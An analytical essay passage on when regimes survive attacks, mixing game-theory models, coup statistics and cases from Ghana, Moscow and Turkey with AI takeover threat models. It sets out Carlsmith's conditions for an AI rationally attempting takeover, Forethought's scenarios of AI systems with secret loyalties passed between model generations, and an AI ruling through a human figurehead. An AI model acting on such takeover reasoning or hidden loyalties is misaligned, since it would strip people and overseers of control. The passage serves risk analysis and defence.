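As described earlier, failed attacks can protect defenders by teaching them how to improve. They can also protect defenders who learn nothing, by discouraging everyone else from attacking. Angeletos and colleagues study a version of the global game in which people can attack repeatedly. The first attack brings down every regime below a certain strength. If a regime survives, everyone knows that it is stronger than that, and knows that everyone else knows, so without new information nobody attacks again.

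New private information can make another attack possible, because the more people learn about the regime, the less weight they give to its past survival. Suppose again that attacking costs 0.4, so that the critical strength approaches 0.6 as private information becomes very precise. Suppose also that people first thought the regime was strong, so their first attack could topple only regimes below 0.4. A regime of strength 0.5 survives that attack but may fall to a later one, while a regime of strength 0.7 will not fall.

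Angeletos and colleagues conclude that a regime's strength may predict whether it eventually falls, but not when, or after how many attacks. Quiet periods, when no attack can occur, may alternate with tense ones, when a large attack is possible but not certain. A few peaceful years could mean that the regime is strong, or only that people haven't yet learned enough to try again.

Random changes in a regime's strength weaken the protection it gets from surviving an attack, whether or not people can see the changes. If its strength can change without anyone noticing, an attack that failed last year is weaker evidence of its strength this year. Angeletos and colleagues find that the basic pattern still holds if these hidden changes are small. When everyone can see the changes, a bad enough one can make a new attack inevitable.

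### Propaganda and shows of force

Defenders can also try to change what people believe. In Edmond's model, the regime spends resources to make itself look stronger than it is, and the media pass on some of the exaggeration. Citizens know that the regime exaggerates, but not by how much.

Edmond finds that propaganda works better on well-informed people than on badly informed ones. When private information is precise, people's estimates are tightly clustered, so a small exaggeration of the regime's strength can deter nearly all of them from attacking. As precision increases without limit, even regimes that a tiny attack could topple survive. When information is very poor, propaganda can backfire. If each extra exaggeration takes more resources than the last, even quite strong regimes fall, and they would be better off if they could promise never to use propaganda.

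Citizens can't subtract the exaggeration, because regimes of different strengths exaggerate by different amounts and no citizen knows how strong their own regime is. They also can't pool what they know. A single opponent with a very precise report could work out the regime's true strength, and would overthrow every regime that a united population could defeat. If many copies of one AI did the work of officials and soldiers and shared all their information, they might behave more like this single opponent than like a crowd.

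The amount of information and its reliability, meaning how much it costs the regime to distort the news, have opposite effects on the regime. When information is already precise and the cost of exaggerating rises in proportion to the size of the exaggeration, a given percentage increase in the amount of information helps the regime, but the same percentage increase in reliability hurts it exactly twice as much. Edmond compares the first effect with the spread of radio in Nazi Germany, where people got more information from media that the regime controlled. Social media also provide more information, but they may be harder to control, so they could weaken a regime overall.

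A government can also discourage attacks by making them harder or riskier to join, for example by putting more police on the streets. Doing so may reveal something about its strength. In Lukyanov's model, governments of middling strength crack down, and people stop attacking because they infer that such a government is not very weak. But if people expect harsher crackdowns, these governments have to crack down harder to get the same effect. When people's private information is accurate, harsher crackdowns help no government. When it is very inaccurate, they help fairly strong governments that don't crack down, because fewer people attack them. Lukyanov also warns, less formally, that people may see a heavy police presence as a sign of fear.

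### Which convention survives many mistakes?

Given enough time, rare mistakes can move a whole population from one convention to another. A convention is something people do because others do it, such as driving on the left or obeying a particular government.

*Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) studies populations in which people usually choose whatever currently works best but occasionally make random mistakes. Peyton Young published a similar analysis the same year. Without mistakes, a convention lasts forever once everyone follows it. With mistakes, the population eventually leaves every convention, but it takes much longer to leave one that takes many simultaneous mistakes to upset. As mistakes become rarer, the population spends nearly all its time in the convention that takes the most mistakes to upset, which economists call stochastically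 stable.

Suppose that 12 officers decide each day which of two governments to obey. Each makes a mistake 5% of the time, independently of the others. If the old government is in power, it falls when at least 4 officers disobey it on the same day. If the new one is in power, it falls only when at least 8 do. (The two sides are evenly matched when 4 officers support the new government and 8 support the old, and a tie counts against whoever is in power.) The chance that at least m officers make a mistake on a given day is the sum of

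C(12, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95¹²⁻ᵏ

for every k from m to 12, where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k officers out of 12.

| Government in power | Mistakes needed to upset it | Chance per day | Average time in power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 4 | 0.22% | About 15 months |
| New | 8 | 1 in 62 million | About 170,000 years |

In the long run, the new government is in power more than 99.999% of the time, even if everyone obeys the old one at the start. Noise protects whichever government is harder to overthrow, which here is the new one. If the old government had been the one that took 8 mistakes to overthrow, the same noise would have protected it almost perfectly.

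The waiting time grows enormously with the size of the group. With 120 officers, the old government would fall when 40 disobeyed on the same day. At the same 5% error rate, this would take about a billion times the age of the universe. Independent mistakes are therefore a realistic danger to a ruling council of 12, but not to a government that depends on a whole army. An army would change sides by accident only if something made many soldiers err together, such as a false report that the president had fled.

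Yet in Macy and Evtushenko's simulations, larger crowds changed faster. A crowd of 1,000 reached a full riot in about 10 steps, compared with 25 for a crowd of 100. In a large group, the share of people making a mistake hardly varies from one moment to the next. If that share is enough to set off the rest, as it was in those crowds, the group tips almost at once. But a large group practically never tips if 5% of its members make mistakes and it takes 33% to set off the rest.

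Much also depends on whether people make mistakes equally often under both conventions. *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations* (Bergin and Lipman, 1996) gives an example in which everyone earns 8 under one convention and 6 under the other. The better-paid convention collapses if about 40% of people abandon it, compared with about 60% for the worse-paid one. With equal mistake rates, a large population therefore eventually spends nearly all its time in the worse-paid convention.

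But people who already earn as much as they can have little reason to experiment, so they may depart from the better-paid convention less often. If the mistake rate is 5% under the worse-paid convention, a rate below about 1.1% under the better-paid one reverses the prediction. Bergin and Lipman prove more generally that any state the population could settle into without mistakes becomes the long-run outcome under some set of small mistake rates. Predicting which convention noise favors therefore requires knowing how often people depart from each one, as well as how many departures each can survive.

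Defenders can influence those rates. In the example with 12 officers, the old government would last as long as the new one if each officer disobeyed it by mistake only 0.24% of the time, or about once in 400 days instead of once in 20 days. Better training or clearer orders might reduce mistakes that much. A usurper who had just taken power could use the same methods to make a fragile new government last.

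## What do coups show about luck and the seizure of power?

Officers change sides in real coups, as they do in these models. In *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, Powell and Thyne define a coup attempt as an illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other members of the state's elite to remove the chief executive. They count an attempt as a success if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. They found 457 attempts in 94 countries, of which 227, or 49.7%, succeeded.

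This success rate seems to count against the argument from noise. If a coup took 20 steps, with no second chances, plotters would need an almost 97% chance of success at each step to have an even chance overall. Perhaps coups take fewer steps than that, or noise disrupts them less than the argument suggests.

But coup attempts are rare, with about one for every 25 country-years (a country-year is one country observed for one year). By 2023, Powell and Thyne's list had grown to 491 attempts, 245 of them successful, in more than 12,000 country-years. These totals may change, because in August 2026 Powell and Thyne tentatively added an attempt in Niger and announced substantial revisions to their data.

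### Why about half of coups succeed

Plotters who fail risk prison or death, so they tend to wait until they think their odds are good. Like the attackers in the global game, they have reason to act only if their chance of success is above a threshold that depends on what they could gain and lose. A plotter with as much to gain as to lose needs at least a 50% chance. If failure is three times as bad as success is good, the plotter needs at least 75%.

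In *When Coups Win*, Capozza (2026) argues that plotters move as soon as their chance of success is high enough to justify the risk. On this account, the success rate of coups reflects what plotters stand to gain and lose, and we can learn little from it about the governments they attack. If plotters' chances rise gradually, they act when they reach that threshold, so the success rate stays close to it.

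Suppose officers get 1,000 opportunities for a coup. In 990 of them, a coup would have a 5% chance of success, and in the other ten it would have a 50% chance. If the officers act only on the best ten, half of their coups succeed, although the average opportunity offers only about a 5.5% chance. Now suppose the world becomes less predictable, and only two opportunities still offer a 50% chance. Half of all coups still succeed, but the expected number of successful coups falls from five to one. Noise can therefore greatly protect a government by reducing the number of coup attempts, even if the success rate stays the same.

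In *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*, Baker, Eltokhy and Guo (2026) report that coup attempts have become less frequent while their success rate has stayed fairly stable. This trend fits the account above, but they point out that it could also reflect stronger governments, smaller rewards from coups or changes in plotters' information. In their model, differences in rewards explain much of the variation in attempts. For example, coups are less common in richer countries and after years of faster growth.

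That result depends on Baker and colleagues' assumption that an attempt occurs whenever a successful coup would benefit the participants, however strong the government is. Capozza believes that plotters also consider their chances of success. If they do, some of what looks like a smaller reward may be a stronger government.

### The plots that never became attempts

The success rate also depends on which failures researchers count. Powell and Thyne leave out plots and rumors, partly because governments sometimes invent them to justify repression. The University of Illinois Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* includes conspiracies, which the center describes as thwarted. From 1945 to early 2026, it lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies.

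| What counts as a try | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Open attempts, Powell and Thyne (1950–2010) | 50% |
| Open attempts, Cline Center (1945–2026) | 54% |
| Open attempts and known conspiracies, Cline Center | 41% |

Even the last figure is probably too high, because nobody records the plots that officers drop. If ten such plots existed for every known conspiracy, the success rate would be 12%. A plot can end when a colonel sounds out a colleague and gets a cold reply, and it will never appear on any list. These early failures matter as much to the argument from noise as tanks that break down on the way to the palace.

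How well researchers can predict coups is also evidence about luck. The strategist Edward Luttwak, quoted in Anderson's *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups* (2016), calls coups "quite unpredictable" because they depend on the ambitions of a few well-placed people. But *The Coup Trap in Latin America* (Cambridge University Press, 2026) describes a statistical model that correctly predicts 80% of the region's successful military coups. If the model is that accurate, the conditions that make a country vulnerable to coups are far from random.

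The 80% figure doesn't account for false alarms, though. Suppose that a successful coup occurs in 2% of country-years, and that a model predicts 80% of them but also wrongly predicts one in 10% of the other country-years. Only 14% of its predictions of a successful coup would be correct. Such a model could identify the dangerous years even if luck had a large influence on whether a successful coup occurred in any one of them.

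### When would an AI take the gamble?

The selection problem would also apply to AI. Carlsmith (2024), in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, asks when an attempt to take over the world would be rational from the AI's own point of view. The answer depends on five things:

- how much the AI values the best option that doesn't involve a takeover
- how much it values having taken over
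- how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way, such as lying or killing
- how likely it is to succeed
- how much it dislikes trying and failing

Let S be the value of success to the AI, after subtracting whatever it dislikes about the route. Let N be the value of its best peaceful option, and F the value of a failed attempt. An attempt is rational if pS + (1 − p)F is more than N, or

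p > (N − F)/(S − F).

| The AI's situation | Success (S) | Peaceful option (N) | Failure (F) | Chance it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content, with much to lose | 100 | 80 | 0 | 80% |
| Discontented | 100 | 20 | 0 | 20% |
| Content, but failure costs it little | 100 | 80 | 75 | 20% |

Suppose noise cuts the chance of success from 90% to 60%. The first AI no longer tries, so the danger from it falls to zero. The other two still try, so the danger from each falls only to 60%. Noise can therefore deter an AI as well as disrupt its plans, but it deters only an AI that has something to lose, and one that expects its developers to replace it next month may have very little to lose.

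Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments for AI risk depend heavily on takeover being easy. If the AI is almost certain to win, it can ignore the consequences of failure. If it also has many routes to power, it can choose one that involves nothing it strongly dislikes. Then even a slight preference for being in control is enough to motivate a takeover. If success is less certain or there are few routes, the AI's other motives matter much more. In a later essay, Carlsmith concludes that people can reduce the danger by shaping both what an AI wants and what options it has, even if they do neither perfectly.

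Whether anyone tries to seize power also depends on what condition they expect the state to be in afterward. Carlsmith observes that someone who would happily accept a peaceful kingdom might not want it as a nuclear wasteland. Capozza finds something similar in coups. If people expect whoever wins to carry out terrible purges, the state can become so unattractive that nobody tries to seize it.

Carlsmith assumes for simplicity that the AI judges its chances fairly well, which human plotters don't always do. Powell and Thyne's list of coup attempts up to 2023 includes 13 in Venezuela, all of which failed. If each had had an even chance of success, all 13 would fail only about once in 8,000 times. The plotters either misjudged their odds or felt they had little to lose, and an AI could do either. Overconfidence would make an AI more likely to attempt a takeover, though the attempt would be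 less likely to succeed.

### Making a fact

*Seizing Power*, a 2014 book by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, examines how coups unfold once they have begun. Singh compiled data on 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000 and conducted about 300 hours of interviews. Much of the book concerns Ghana, which according to Anderson had ten coups or attempts between 1967 and 1981.

According to the War on the Rocks review of Singh's book, Singh sees a coup as a coordination game in which officers tend to join the side they think most others support. Singh rejects two common views of coups. One is that a coup is like a battle, which the side with better weapons and tactics should win, and the other is that it is like an election, in which officers back the side they prefer.

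Plotters therefore try to convince the rest of the army that the coup has already succeeded, which Singh calls "making a fact". A radio station can matter more than an arms depot, because a confident broadcast reaches every barracks at once and each officer knows that the others have heard it. If nobody contradicts the announcement, officers who dislike the plotters may still obey them, which makes the claim true.

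A coup's chance of success depends partly on its leaders' rank. Generals can call a meeting or send orders through the normal chain of command, so they can often settle the outcome before anyone fires a shot. Middle-ranking officers command troops but usually have to seize public symbols of power, such as the broadcaster, to look like winners. Ordinary soldiers have neither the authority nor the contacts and may first have to overcome their own superiors. Singh found that coups by senior officers succeeded most often and coups from the lowest ranks least often. Eschenauer-Engler and Herre (2023), in *Coup leaders*, examined 474 coups and found that senior officers were the largest group of leaders, but middle and lower ranks still led a substantial share.

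In Capozza's theory, weapons are also only one source of strength, alongside command and closeness to the ruler. This helps explain the paper's claim that the plotters with the least firepower succeed most often. Capozza adds that officers who expect the winners to purge the losers have a reason to choose a side early. Fear of a purge can therefore speed up a coup, until joining it looks as dangerous as resisting it.

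Whether crowds help is less clear. Capozza holds that extra numbers alone add nothing to a coup. Yet in the data that Baker and colleagues use, 71 of the 82 coups with wide popular participation (87%) succeeded, compared with 55% of those that were neither popular nor merely conspiratorial. Crowds may have helped these coups succeed, or they may have come out because the plotters were already winning, as Singh's account would suggest.

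### A success in Ghana and failures in Moscow and Turkey

In May 1979 Jerry Rawlings, a junior air force officer in Ghana, led a small mutiny that failed within hours. The government tried him publicly, and his speeches from the dock made him popular with ordinary soldiers. On June 4 some of them broke into the prison and freed him, and he announced a revolt on the radio. Loyal troops resisted, but the army's commander died in the fighting, and the government fell.

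Rawlings's first attempt was a mistake, and its failure should have exposed him and ended his bid for power. The government then erred by holding his trial in public. He could not have planned his rescue from a cell, and neither side could have known who would survive the fighting, so luck played a large part in the outcome. In this case it helped a usurper from the lower ranks, though such usurpers usually lose.

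The plotters in Moscow in August 1991 started in a far stronger position. They included the Soviet vice president, the defense minister and the head of the KGB, the security service. They confined President Mikhail Gorbachev to a holiday home in Crimea and sent tanks into the capital. But they failed to arrest Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, who reached the parliament building, climbed onto a tank and denounced them. At a press conference, the hands of the vice president, the supposed new leader, visibly shook. That evening, state television news showed Yeltsin on the tank. The troops never stormed the parliament, and the coup collapsed on its third day.

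Most of this was the plotters' own error. They controlled the forces that could have detained Yeltsin, and they had time to prepare an announcement. The trembling hands and the news report were closer to chance, but they did so much damage only because the plotters had left a rival free to contradict them. Singh, whose final chapter covers Moscow, would say that the plotters failed to make a fact.

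*If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, a study of coups from 1950 to 2017, found that plotters who capture the leader are more likely to succeed, though the plotters in Moscow did so and still failed. Strong plotters may be more likely both to capture the leader and to succeed anyway, so the capture may explain only part of the difference.

On July 15, 2016, coup plotters in Turkey failed to capture President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. They had planned to start at three in the morning, but an officer warned the intelligence agency that afternoon, and they moved the start to the evening, when the streets were still full. Erdoğan left a seaside hotel before the soldiers arrived, then appeared by video call on a private television channel and asked people to go outside and resist. The plotters had forced a presenter on the state broadcaster to read their statement, but other channels stayed on air. Senior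 commanders announced that they opposed the coup, and it was over by the next day.

Erdoğan's escape was partly luck, since a slightly different timetable could have prevented it. The plotters' failure to silence the other channels was an error. The warning involved both luck and error. Nobody could have predicted that this officer would talk on this day, but in a large plot someone is likely to talk. If 1,000 people know about a plan and each has a one in 1,000 chance of revealing it, the chance that nobody does is only 37%. With ten people, it is 99%.

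These judgments are made in hindsight. If the coups in Moscow and Turkey had succeeded, historians might call the same improvisations bold. Successful plotters also make mistakes, as Rawlings did in May, but people have less reason to list them.

The two failures also had very different consequences. Erdoğan emerged stronger and purged the army and civil service. Gorbachev returned to Moscow with little authority left. Yeltsin, who had been neither a usurper nor the head of the Soviet state, took the initiative and gained the most from the coup, and by the end of the year the Soviet Union had dissolved. The fifth premise of the argument from noise, that a failed attempt leaves the defenders in place, held in Turkey but not in Moscow.

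### Short plans from inside the state

Successful plotters reduce the number of steps that noise can disrupt. They don't have to build an army or invent a weapon, because both already exist and are controlled by a small number of people. If a coup has five steps that must all succeed, each step needs an 87% chance of success for the coup to have an even chance overall. That is demanding, but much easier than the 97% each step would need if there were 20.

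Powell and Thyne's figures apply only to plotters who start inside the state, because their definition of a coup requires it. They excluded 153 supposed coups that were really attacks by rebels or insurgents, and another 18 that were led by foreign governments or mercenaries. The 50% success rate therefore does not apply to an outsider, such as an AI that has escaped from a laboratory and has no official role. It is more relevant to an AI that already runs part of a ministry or an army.

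A general takes several decades to reach a position from which he could attempt a coup, but those decades aren't a plan for a coup in which every step has to succeed. Most officers who reach high rank were pursuing a career, and one who missed a promotion could try again the next year. An AI could reach a similar position just as gradually, because people found it useful.

Defenders can therefore protect themselves by keeping rivals out of positions inside the regime. According to a work published by Cambridge University Press, rulers in Mexico and Nicaragua removed rivals from the security forces and bought off or exiled their civilian opponents, and the resulting dictatorships lasted unusually long. But governments often take such precautions because they are already in danger. Baker and colleagues find that measures against coups are more common in weaker regimes, and suggest that weakness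 leads to the measures rather than resulting from them.

### Coups with fewer accomplices

Plotters need other people's help, which gives governments some protection against coups. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI, argues that AI could remove much of this protection. Even dictators now depend on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse an order or expose a plot. If AI systems did these jobs and obeyed one person, that person could seize power with very few human supporters, even in an established democracy.

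Forethought describes three ways people could use AI to seize power. A head of state could insist that military robots obey presidential orders, and their makers might train them to follow both the president and the law without specifying which comes first. The head of an AI company could give its systems a secret loyalty and have each generation pass it on to the next, until armies and governments were using systems with that loyalty. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to design weapons, hack military systems or plan strategy. They might not need to control the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening.

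Each accomplice that AI replaces is one fewer person who could make a coup fail. In the example above, cutting the number of people who know about the plan from 1,000 to ten raises the chance that nobody reveals it from 37% to 99%. AI soldiers that obey automatically also wouldn't wait to see which side was winning, so the usurper would have less need to convince others that the coup was certain to succeed.

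However, a hidden loyalty shared by every robot could fail everywhere at once if an auditor found it, whereas human accomplices betray a plot one at a time. Forethought recommends audits for such loyalties, along with rules that forbid AI systems to help with coups and limits on how many military systems one person can direct. It also recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent suppliers. If a usurper needs systems from three suppliers and has a 20% chance of corrupting each, the chance of corrupting all three is 0.8%. That chance would be higher if the suppliers shared code or relied on the same underlying model.

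Forethought says that these dangers depend on AI far more capable than the systems of early 2025, and that two of the three also require governments or armies to rely on it. The usurpers it considers are mainly human, but it warns that someone might stage a coup with AI systems without knowing that the systems have goals of their own. The coup might succeed until the AI systems took power from that person.

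### From one country to the whole world

A coup is a much smaller task than taking over the world. The plotters remove a few people at the top, and the army, the tax offices and the power stations usually carry on under the new leaders. Holding power for seven days counts as a success. Nobody has seized control of the world, so there is no success rate for that.

If a usurper needed separate coups in ten countries, each with an even chance, all ten would succeed about once in 1,000 tries. Governments that saw the first coup would also prepare to resist the later ones. But Forethought argues that one coup might be enough if it took place in the country leading the world in AI, because very rapid progress could give that country overwhelming power over all the others. The usurper would then need far fewer steps to succeed, and the first would resemble the coups in Powell and Thyne's list.

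The survival of the state also helps whoever captures it. Officials who worked for the old government out of habit will often keep working for the new one, so a usurper who gets through the first week inherits much of the defender's advantage. Human plotters benefit from looking familiar, since one general's orders sound much like another's. An AI might not get the same obedience if it openly claimed to be in charge, but it could if it gave its orders through a president or a general.
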